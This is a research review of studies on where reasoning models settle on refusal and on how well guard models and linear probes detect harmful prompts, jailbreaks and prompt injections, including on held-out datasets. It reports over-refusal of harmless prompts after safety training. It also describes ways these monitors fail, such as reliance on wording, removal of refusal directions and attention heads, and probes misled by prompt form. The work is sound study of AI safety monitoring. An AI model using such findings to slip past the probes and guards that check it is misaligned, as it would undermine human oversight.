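| R1-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 37.3 | 41.9 | 2.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B, AdvBench | 35.0 | 37.9 | 0.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 49.2 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AdvBench | 50.3 | 56.4 | 2.5 |

Placing the learned token at the front of the prompt made both models less safe than using no token. Different training settings might have made that token work better, but the gap is large enough to suggest that position matters.

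The protection also made the models refuse more harmless prompts. On XSTest, over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in R1-Llama-8B, from 13.2% to 37.2% in R1-Qwen-7B, and from 1.6% to 11.2% in Qwen3-8B, a newer model that was already much safer. In the two R1 models, scores on two tests of knowledge and science fell by 1 to 4 points, while maths scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

The learned token also protects less well against attacks than against plain requests. With the token, the success rates of two kinds of attack on the R1 models fell from 51–65% to 16–25%. Fine-tuning the whole model on a similar set of examples lowered them to 4–15%, but caused even more over-refusal. Yang and colleagues suggest that some attacks keep the model from recognising the harm, in which case a token that helps the model act on what it has recognised would be of little use.

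### Does the model overlook the harmful words?

The researchers also investigated why the reasoning models start with "Okay" and found that the late layers favour "Okay" and "Alright" whether or not the model eventually refuses. So although forcing a different first token can change the outcome, the token that the model normally writes is of little use for predicting whether it will refuse, as Ri and colleagues also found.

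Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients to see which words of the prompt favoured the opening. They measured each word's contribution to "Okay" over "Sorry" in the reasoning model, and to "Sorry" over "Okay" in the chat model. They separated instruction and formatting tokens, such as "Write" and line breaks, from words that name something harmful.

They then calculated two numbers for each prompt. The dominance ratio is the highest score of any instruction token divided by the highest score of any harmful word. The harmful rank is the position of the highest-scoring harmful word when all the tokens are sorted from highest score to lowest, so a smaller number means a more prominent word.

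| Reasoning model's final answer | Ratio, chat model | Ratio, reasoning model | Rank, chat model | Rank, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.87 | 3.28 | 5.32 | 4.38 |
| Harmful | 2.19 | 3.50 | 5.63 | 3.72 |

The ratio suggests that instruction words dominate more in the reasoning model. But harmful words also rank higher in that model's list, and highest on the prompts it goes on to answer. Both can be true, because a harmful word could rank fourth with a score far below the first word's, or sixth with a score close to it.

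Yang and colleagues conclude that the focus on instructions effectively blinds the model to the harmful subject. The ranks are evidence against this. They are also hard to compare, because the scores measure support for opposite words in the two models. If the scores are signed, a high rank in the reasoning model means the harmful word favoured "Okay". The model also writes "Okay" before refusals, so explaining why it chose that word doesn't explain why some answers are harmful.

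### The first sentence

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's reasoning trace affects its final answer. They gave four reasoning models 2,446 prompts, many of them harmful and some borderline. Each model generated five traces per prompt and five final answers from each trace. A judge model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

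If the model has already decided before it starts to reason, all 25 answers should be alike. If the trace decides, answers that share a trace should be alike, while answers from different traces may differ. Suppose that one trace always leads to a score of 0 and another always leads to 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 over all the answers but zero within each trace. The averages over all prompts were:

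| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the decrease comes from the smaller sample, because the standard deviation of five answers tends to be lower than that of 25, especially when one outcome is rare. That can't explain the fifteenfold decrease in GPT-OSS-20B. Each model also had prompts for which some traces almost always led to refusal and others almost always led to compliance, which would be very unlikely by chance. But GPT-OSS-20B's low starting value shows that, for most prompts, its answer hardly depended on which trace it wrote.

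Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace the outcome is settled, using 32 prompts per model for which the trace clearly mattered. They kept the first sentence of a trace and let the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence in R1-Llama-8B, but became consistent more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

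The researchers also started R1-Llama-8B with different first sentences and generated 15 answers from each. First sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For one request about identity theft, average compliance ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 depending on the first sentence. Those that described the request as coming from another person usually led to refusal. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-Qwen-7B, possibly because both models learned to reason from R1.

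This is strong evidence that one sentence can decide the answer to some prompts in a distilled model. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose prompts with varying outcomes. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B has several possible causes, since that model is larger and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety rules.

### A key sentence later in the trace

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) places the important moment slightly later, in what it calls the key sentence. The paper observed that reasoning models first restate the user's request and then begin to work out how to respond. The key sentence is the one right after the restatement. The answer is likely to be safe if that sentence raises a concern, and harmful if it goes straight to the task.

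They checked this by hand on 30 responses to harmful requests from R1-Llama-8B and 30 from a version with extra safety training. All 60 began by restating the request. In 26 of the first 30 and all of the second 30, a key sentence followed that indicated whether the whole response was safe. The sample is small, and such a sentence is easier to recognise when you can see how the response ends. The check also doesn't establish that the key sentence causes the outcome it predicts.

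*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in reasoning traces that GPT-4o divided into labelled steps. In a typical safe trace, the model works out what the user wants, flags a legal or ethical problem and then turns to a safer alternative. In a typical unsafe trace, the model goes straight from the user's intention to harmful content, and flags the problem only afterwards, if at all. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators 89% of the time.

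The restatement may already contain enough information for the model to refuse. Zhou and colleagues took 148 restatements from successful attacks on the safety-trained model and asked the same model to judge, from the restatement alone, whether the original request was safe. It was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 59.9% for GPT-4o. All of these requests were harmful, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

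To help models use this information, the researchers added two tasks to ordinary safety training. In one, small classifiers predict whether the request is safe from the model's hidden states before the key sentence, and the training adjusts the model to make the prediction easier. In the other, the model has to write the key sentence with the original request hidden, so that it must rely on its own restatement. The results, in percent, compare the original R1 models with ordinary safety training and with the added tasks:

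| Model | Harmful answers: original, ordinary, added tasks | Harmless XSTest prompts answered: original, ordinary, added tasks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 51.9, 25.6, 17.8 | 94.4, 77.2, 70.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 49.5, 23.2, 16.3 | 96.8, 82.6, 78.2 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 36.9, 17.6, 11.1 | 97.4, 87.4, 83.2 |

The harm figures are averages over six tests, including attacks. The added tasks made the models safer but also made them refuse more harmless prompts, so some of the improvement might come from the models refusing more often in general.

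### A drop at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from normal answers to harmless ones, and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning trace. In reasoning models that often gave harmful answers, including R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, the probe's refusal score rose gradually, levelled off and then fell sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

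They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that work against refusal at these final tokens. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, which is good evidence that the final step can still change the answer. But they tested this only on harmful requests, and they acknowledge that switching off heads could damage other abilities.

Yin and colleagues' suggestion that the models intended to refuse until the last moment is less certain. The probe's training examples differed in how harmful they were as well as in whether the model refused, so a high score during the reasoning could just mean that the text was about something harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. If something similar happens here, the score could fall at the closing tokens because the hidden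 states there reflect the model's decision rather than the subject.

*Any-Depth Alignment* also tested what happens when the template tokens that normally introduce an answer are inserted partway through it. Hidden states at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much better than those at the last ordinary word, and the separation improved when the tokens were inserted later in the answer. So information about harm can remain available long after the opening, even if the model doesn't use it.

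Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training data, picking the 700 examples with the largest drops from about 40,000. Training on these lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5% in R1-Llama-8B and from 31% to 3% in R1-Qwen-7B, nearly as low as training on the full set did. Their main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly selected examples, so a small set chosen without regard to the drop might have worked just as well.

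### Do the studies agree?

All four of these locations come from studies that included R1-Llama-8B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. The studies used different kinds of evidence:

| Study | Important point in the trace | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | First token | Changing it changes the outcome |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Often the first sentence, for selected prompts | Outcomes stop varying once it is fixed |
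| Zhou and colleagues | Sentence after the restatement | It predicts the outcome |
| Yin and colleagues | Closing template tokens | Switching off heads changes the outcome |

Several of these findings can be true together, because a researcher may be able to change the outcome at many points. An edit that works at the last token doesn't mean that the model normally decides there. Similarly, forcing "Safety" as the first token can redirect the reasoning, but the model almost never starts that way by itself.

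The two findings about sentences are harder to reconcile. The first sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested mostly restated the request. If their wording already settles whether the answer is safe, the key sentence comes too late to decide it and mostly reflects a decision the model has already made. Researchers could test this by keeping the restatement, swapping the key sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

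The two drops in the refusal signal also seem to conflict, since one comes at the start of the trace and the other at the end. But the two teams measured the signal differently. Yang and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a chat model, while Yin and colleagues used a probe on the reasoning model alone. Yin and colleagues also put traces of different lengths on a common scale from 0 to 100, which could hide a brief dip at a single token.

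The middle of the trace probably matters too. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the two R1 models refused more often, which would not have happened if the first sentence always decided whether they refused. Ri and colleagues found that answers sampled after the first fifth of a trace were mostly consistent in whether they refused. This suggests that the decision is usually made early, though there may be exceptions.

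There is less evidence that refusal depends on a single internal direction in these models. Removing the refusal direction made the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested more likely to give harmful answers, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. None of the four studies tested a leading commercial model.

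### Can guard models find the unsafe passage?

If a short passage makes a reasoning trace unsafe, a guard model (a separate safety classifier such as Llama Guard) should be able to identify that passage. Most guard models were trained on prompts and final answers, and they do worse on reasoning. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six moderation tools on output from three commercial models, and every tool scored lower on the traces than on the answers. The researchers attribute the gap to long traces that contain harmful steps but reach a safe conclusion.

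*TRACE* confirms the difference with 18 guard models, although the best ones now do fairly well. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a guard model catches most unsafe texts and most of the texts it flags are unsafe. The average score was 76% for prompts, 71% for final answers and 66% for reasoning traces. The best score on traces was 84%.

The benchmark also tests whether guard models can find the passages that justify their verdicts. Three other language models marked the relevant passages in each text, and human annotators handled the cases in which none of them gave a usable quotation. Only four of the 18 guard models explain their verdicts. The researchers measured the overlap between the words in these explanations and the words in the marked passages:

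$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in explanation} + \text{words in marked passage}}$$

The scores were 10% to 12% for prompts, 13% to 15% for traces, and 10% to 14% for final answers. The same guard models were much better at classifying traces, with F1 scores of 77% to 84%, than at quoting the evidence.

These overlap scores probably exaggerate the problem. If a 90-word explanation includes all 10 words of the marked passage, it scores only 20%. An explanation that correctly describes the passage in different words could score close to zero. The measure also can't show which words influenced the verdict, because a guard model may quote one passage and base its verdict on another. Deleting the marked passage and running the guard model again would be a more direct test.

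## Do probes detect harmfulness or the style of their training data?

Probes can be used in place of guard models and need less compute. Probes for harmful prompts score close to 100% in many published tests, but these tests often take their prompts from the datasets used to train the probes, so a probe can pass without detecting harm.

### The usual recipe

To build a probe, researchers take a collection of harmful prompts, such as AdvBench, and a collection of everyday ones, such as Alpaca. They run the model on every prompt and save the hidden state $h$ of the last token, often at the last layer. They label everything from the first collection harmful and everything from the second harmless. Then they fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

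$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe flags a prompt if its score $s$ is above zero. Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that prompts in the harmful collection get positive scores and prompts in the harmless one get negative scores.

The labels only record which dataset a prompt came from, so a probe can predict them using any other difference between the datasets, including prompt length, instead of harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUC of 0.69 using only the number of tokens in each prompt.

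Suppose that a hidden state had just two numbers. One is 1 if the prompt is harmful, and the other is 1 if its phrasing is typical of the harmful collection. Here are two possible classifiers:

| Prompt | Harm | Style | harm + 3 × style − 2 | 3 × harm + style − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typical style | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless, other style | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Harmful, other style | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
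| Harmless, typical style | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both classifiers label every prompt in the top two rows correctly. If the training and test data contain only such prompts, the results don't show whether a classifier relies on harm or on style. The style classifier gets the other two rows wrong. In practice, a linear classifier tends to rely most on whichever difference is largest in the hidden states.

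### Near-perfect probes that miss most harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this method on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, its accuracy was above 98%.

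They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets that had played no part in training. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts. These are the results for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Harmful training set | Correct on familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly (harmless) flagged |
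|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.0 |

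In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix that, as it could if the probe detected few harmful prompts but still scored them above harmless ones.

The likely reason is that the prompts differ in form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would do very well on data like its training data and miss almost every prompt in AdvBench.

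Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short phrases occur in each dataset. On familiar data, these classifiers were right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. Such counts are therefore enough for high accuracy on familiar data, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on words.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier helped little. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the prompt, already classified 94% to 98% of familiar prompts correctly. They caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 32% to 46% for the middle layer and 34% to 43% for the last. Logistic regression and a small neural network had much the same problems as the support vector machine.

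Wang and colleagues write that probes did slightly better on unseen data in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but this was true of only one of the three pairs they tested. Detection was higher in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B (34.2%, against 33.1% in the base model), but lower in those of Llama 3.1 8B (41.7%, against 46.7%) and Qwen2.5 14B (43.4%, against 45.7%).

All these probes used only the last token, which may be part of the problem. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), last-token probes scored 20.5 AUC points lower on average than probes that took the maximum over many tokens. But in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), taking the maximum of GPT-4o's hidden states over many tokens made the probes worse.

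### Replacing "bomb" with "bread"

To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are harmless, so a probe that detects harm should label them harmless.

The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful across three models and four datasets. For example, a probe on Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 24.4% on the cleaned version of AdvBench, which means it still classified about three quarters of the prompts as harmful.

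GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. Converted into the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, the results are:

| Model | Cleaned AdvBench | Paraphrased AdvBench | Cleaned HarmBench | Paraphrased HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6 | 17.3 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
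| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 4.0 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6 | 0.2 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

Both versions are meant to be equally harmless, so the form of the request must account for much of the difference.

The paper's interpretation of this test is partly wrong. The caption to the results says that the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", although their accuracy was low. The text also predicts that a probe that detected harmfulness would do much worse on the cleaned prompts, but such a probe should do well, because it would classify them as harmless. The text then attributes the low accuracy to the removal of surface cues, but the cleaning left most of the phrasing in place, and that phrasing seems to have caused the errors. The later discussion of paraphrasing gives the correct interpretation.

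The test has some weaknesses too. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned prompts are probably strange. A probe with only two labels must still assign one of them to strange text. The paraphrases may also have become more like Alpaca, since a language model wrote both. A useful control would be to paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes stopped flagging those as well, they would be responding almost entirely to form.

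Wang and colleagues also ran the probes on the harmless prompts in XSTest and found false-positive rates of 40% to 80%, which they attribute to trigger words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives similar examples of probes flagging discussions of game strategy because of isolated keywords. But most XSTest prompts are questions, so their form may also have contributed to the false positives.

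Alarming words don't always trigger a probe. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models. With thresholds meant to catch about 95% of AdvBench-style prompts, the probes flagged at most 3 of the same 250 XSTest prompts. The kinds of mistakes a probe makes therefore depend a lot on how researchers build it.

### Probing a model before it has learned anything

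If a probe finds harmfulness in a model, it should do badly on a model that has barely begun training. Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, tested this with 39 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at different stages of training. They used harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, sorted into seven kinds of harm, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. For each version and kind of harm, the probe was the difference between the average layer 15 hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts.

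The AUC was already about 0.9 or higher in the earliest version of the model, when its weights were close to their random starting values. This is possible because every token has its own random vector from the start. If some words are common in one dataset and rare in the other, the average hidden states will differ, and a linear probe can use that difference. A few distinctive tokens are enough for the probe to tell the datasets apart, even if the model hasn't learned what they mean.

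Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different words but the same meaning. In the earliest versions of the model being probed, the AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose unevenly during training and was high in the finished model. So training does seem to add information that a probe can use when the vocabulary changes.

They also reused the rewritten prompts of Wang and colleagues to measure how well a probe separated the harmful originals from the harmless rewrites. With the cleaned prompts, the probe was near chance on the almost untrained model, with an AUC of about 0.5 to 0.7, and generally did better on later versions. With the paraphrased prompts, it again did surprisingly well on early versions. Paraphrasing only the harmless prompts had created a new difference in style that the probe could use.

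When training labels were assigned at random, the average AUC was 0.51, so the method doesn't produce the high early scores by itself. A probe for whether statements were true started much lower and improved gradually, which suggests that the high early scores depended on the harm datasets. But the researchers point out that the truthfulness data may contain fewer shortcuts.

A high AUC was also weak evidence that a direction affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers added directions from different stages of training to the finished model, the earliest ones didn't control refusal reliably and often made the answers incoherent. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onward changed the refusal rate more predictably, although the effects were modest until the chat training that follows pretraining.

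### Asking the model instead

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, with "Yes" or "No" as the only permitted answers. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
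| HarmBench (harmful) | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.5 |

When asked, Qwen2.5 14B recognised 96.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful, while probes on its hidden states caught 2% or 31%, depending on their training data. Since the model can evidently recognise harm in these prompts, the probes may have missed it because the contrast in their training data let them rely on something easier to detect. It is also possible that the model computes some of this information only when asked.

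However, Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models about the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where the wording is misleading. Near-perfect answers on openly harmful and plainly harmless prompts don't show that the models would do better than the probes on these harder ones.

Schwarz used a harder comparison: pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as misusing a malicious program and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Qwen2.5 32B picked out the harmful request in 144 of 151 pairs, whichever request came first.

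Picking the harmful request out of a pair is easier than judging each request alone. In a separate set of 70 pairs, the probe on Qwen2.5 32B gave the harmful request the higher score in 65. Its main problem was that the harmless request in one pair often scored higher than the harmful request in another, so no single threshold worked well for all the pairs.

Tillman and Mossing compared probes with asking a model directly, both for detecting harassment and violence and on two tasks unrelated to harmful content. Asking GPT-4o worked well without labelled examples, but probes were more accurate when they had enough training data. Asking also takes extra computation, and they warn that a model might answer deceptively in some situations.

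They also combined the methods by adding a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and probing the last token. This generally worked best when there were few training examples. The question may cause the model to gather the relevant information at the token the probe reads.

The question doesn't have to mention harm. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added different instructions after the prompt and tested the probes on datasets they hadn't been trained on. The changes in AUC, in points, were:

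| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |

The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", except when the researchers allowed very few false alarms. David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from asking for a classification, and they don't claim that the resulting probe detects actual harmfulness.

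### Harder harmless examples

To test whether a probe relies on an easy contrast, researchers can replace everyday prompts with harmless ones that resemble the harmful prompts. Balani and Panda did this with XSTest, where prompt length alone separates the two classes barely better than chance (AUC 0.53). In English, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUC of 0.997 on XSTest, compared with 1.000 on AdvBench and Alpaca. The best of the model's 28 layers was layer 23 for XSTest and layer 13 for AdvBench and Alpaca, which suggests that the harder distinction requires more processing.

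The English results are probably too favourable. XSTest contains many prompts of the same type, and if the researchers split them at random, similar prompts end up in both training and testing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) avoided this by holding out each type of harmless prompt together with its harmful counterparts. The AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 in four base models.

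The best classifier that used only the text reached 0.73 on the same prompts, so the probes had learned something beyond simple text features. Their advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the hard harmless prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca prompts. Some of the hard prompts may actually be harmful, but probably too few to explain the difference.

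Balani and Panda also translated the prompts into nine other languages and applied the English probe to them. With AdvBench and Alpaca, the AUC stayed above 0.97 in Qwen2.5 7B. With XSTest, it fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.56 in Amharic. Poor translation may explain some of the drop in Amharic, but the Telugu translations scored about as well as the Vietnamese ones on an automatic quality check, and the AUC fell by only 0.02 in Vietnamese. A probe tested only on easy datasets like AdvBench and Alpaca can therefore appear to work in every language.

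Schwarz's same-topic pairs are harder still. On these pairs, the AUCs of the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca fell from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests. The probes took the maximum over all tokens, so reliance on the last token can't explain the failure. Text classifiers trained on the same data fell further, to between 0.54 and 0.57. The probes had therefore learned more than vocabulary, but much of what they learned was probably about dangerous topics rather than what the user intended.

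Training new probes on some of the pairs raised the AUC to at least 0.98 on the others. But text classifiers trained on the pairs also reached about 0.95, so even these matched requests differ in wording in ways that predict the label. Language models wrote the requests, which may have made these differences more regular.

Broader training data may help as well. Schwarz fitted probes to about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, and the best method reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on the pairs without training on them. Those probes also used the chat template and pooled tokens differently, so the broader data may not explain all of the improvement. With thresholds set in advance, these probes and a related set still flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate requests.

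Training on hard examples can also shift a probe's errors to another kind of prompt. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes on 15 chat models with up to 2,000 examples per class, including harmless prompts that sound harmful. They tested the probes on 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, such as harmful requests in slang and harmless ones with alarming words.

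For comparison, they trained text classifiers on the same examples. Some counted words, and others used sentence embeddings, in which a small separate model turns each text into a single vector. With the full training set, the median AUCs were:

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | 0.79 |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last instruction token, linear | 0.81 |
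| Probe at the last instruction token, small neural network | 0.81 |

The probes were no better overall than classifiers that had no access to the chat model's hidden states. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, did worse than a word-count classifier in every model. The linear probe's one clear advantage was on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where its AUC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's.

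The probes also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with alarming words better than the models' refusals did. Mishra and colleagues set a probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts with alarming words as the model refused. The probe then caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused. But at that threshold, the linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of an attack, while the models refused only 4% of them. In training, the probes had learned to allow alarming words in harmless requests, but not unusual framing.

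## How well do detectors work on attacks and datasets they have not seen?

Probes trained on many datasets still score most new harmful prompts above most harmless ones. But they catch anywhere from almost none to almost all of the harmful prompts, depending on the dataset and the model, and good results on familiar data don't predict how many they will catch. Results for text-based guard models vary just as much.

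### Holding out one dataset at a time

The probes that Wang and colleagues tested were each trained on only two datasets, and they failed on new data. A probe trained on a wider mix of datasets might learn what harmful prompts have in common. To check this, researchers need a test on which a probe can't do better by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

The usual test, cross-validation, shuffles the prompts from all the datasets, trains the detector on four fifths of them and tests it on the rest, repeating until every prompt has been tested once. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead sets aside a whole dataset each time.

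Suppose there are three datasets. AdvBench is all harmful, Dolly is all harmless, and SafeGuard, a collection for testing security tools, has both kinds. The researcher trains three probes:

| Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly and SafeGuard | AdvBench | share of harmful prompts caught |
| AdvBench and SafeGuard | Dolly | share of harmless prompts flagged |
| AdvBench and Dolly | SafeGuard | both, and an AUC |

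In cross-validation, a probe can get AdvBench right by recognising its blunt one-line commands. The probe in the first row has no AdvBench prompts to learn this from. In general, if $f_{-i}$ is the probe trained on every dataset except $D_i$, then

$$\text{result}_i = \text{Metric}(f_{-i}, D_i)$$

A dataset with only one kind of prompt has no AUC of its own, so researchers often combine the scores from all the rounds and calculate a single AUC. These scores come from different probes and may not share a scale. The combined AUC can therefore fall even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well.

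The test is also less strict when the datasets are similar. If the same people built two of them in the same way, holding out one leaves very similar examples in the training data. The test measures performance on new data, not against people who are trying to evade the detector. Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published ones, so a detector that does well on this test may still fail against them.

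### From 0.996 to 0.912

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training. They also include prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, code or other data that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17 rounds of testing.

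The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at the marker that closes the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Three other models had gaps too:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
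| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, so one of the printed figures must be slightly wrong.) A larger model does not close the gap by itself, since a probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.910.

The true gaps may be a little wider. Fomin chose layers partly by how well they did on the held-out datasets, which favours the probes. Some harmless prompts also appear in more than one dataset, so holding out a dataset doesn't always remove all of its prompts from training.

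Fomin and Elad David, the first author of two related papers discussed below, both work for Zenity, a security company that has its own products for detecting attacks on AI agents. The company has an interest in showing that other tools miss attacks. But the fall in AUC makes Fomin's own probe look worse too, and others can check the result because the datasets and code are public.

### The average conceals large differences

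With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Llama probe caught 43% of one harmful dataset and 99% of another. These are the results for all the datasets that contain only one kind of prompt, in percent:

| Harmful dataset | Caught | Harmless dataset | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 42.8 | Dolly | 0.4 |
| Yanismiraoui (jailbreaks) | 55.8 | OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0 |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | 71.4 | SoftAge (varied prompts) | 4.9 |
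| Mosscap (password extraction) | 79.4 | 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6 |
| AdvBench | 90.8 | Enron (business emails) | 17.4 |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool results) | 98.9 | | |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of harmful requests, yet the results differ by 48 points. Training on either one probably helps the probe catch requests from the other. When Fomin held out both at once, the share caught across the two fell from 71% to 45%.

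No layer or token position was best for every dataset. Moving the probe four tokens later, to the last template token before the answer, raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. If the model stored a general signal of harmfulness at one of these tokens, a probe there should have done well on every dataset.

The results also do not carry over between models. The Llama probe caught nearly all the attacks in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen3.5 2B caught none. The Llama probe's high score may have little to do with recognising attacks. InjecAgent consists of conversations in which an agent calls outside tools. A probe that flagged every such conversation would have scored 100%, and the collection had no purely harmless dataset of that kind to reveal the false alarms.

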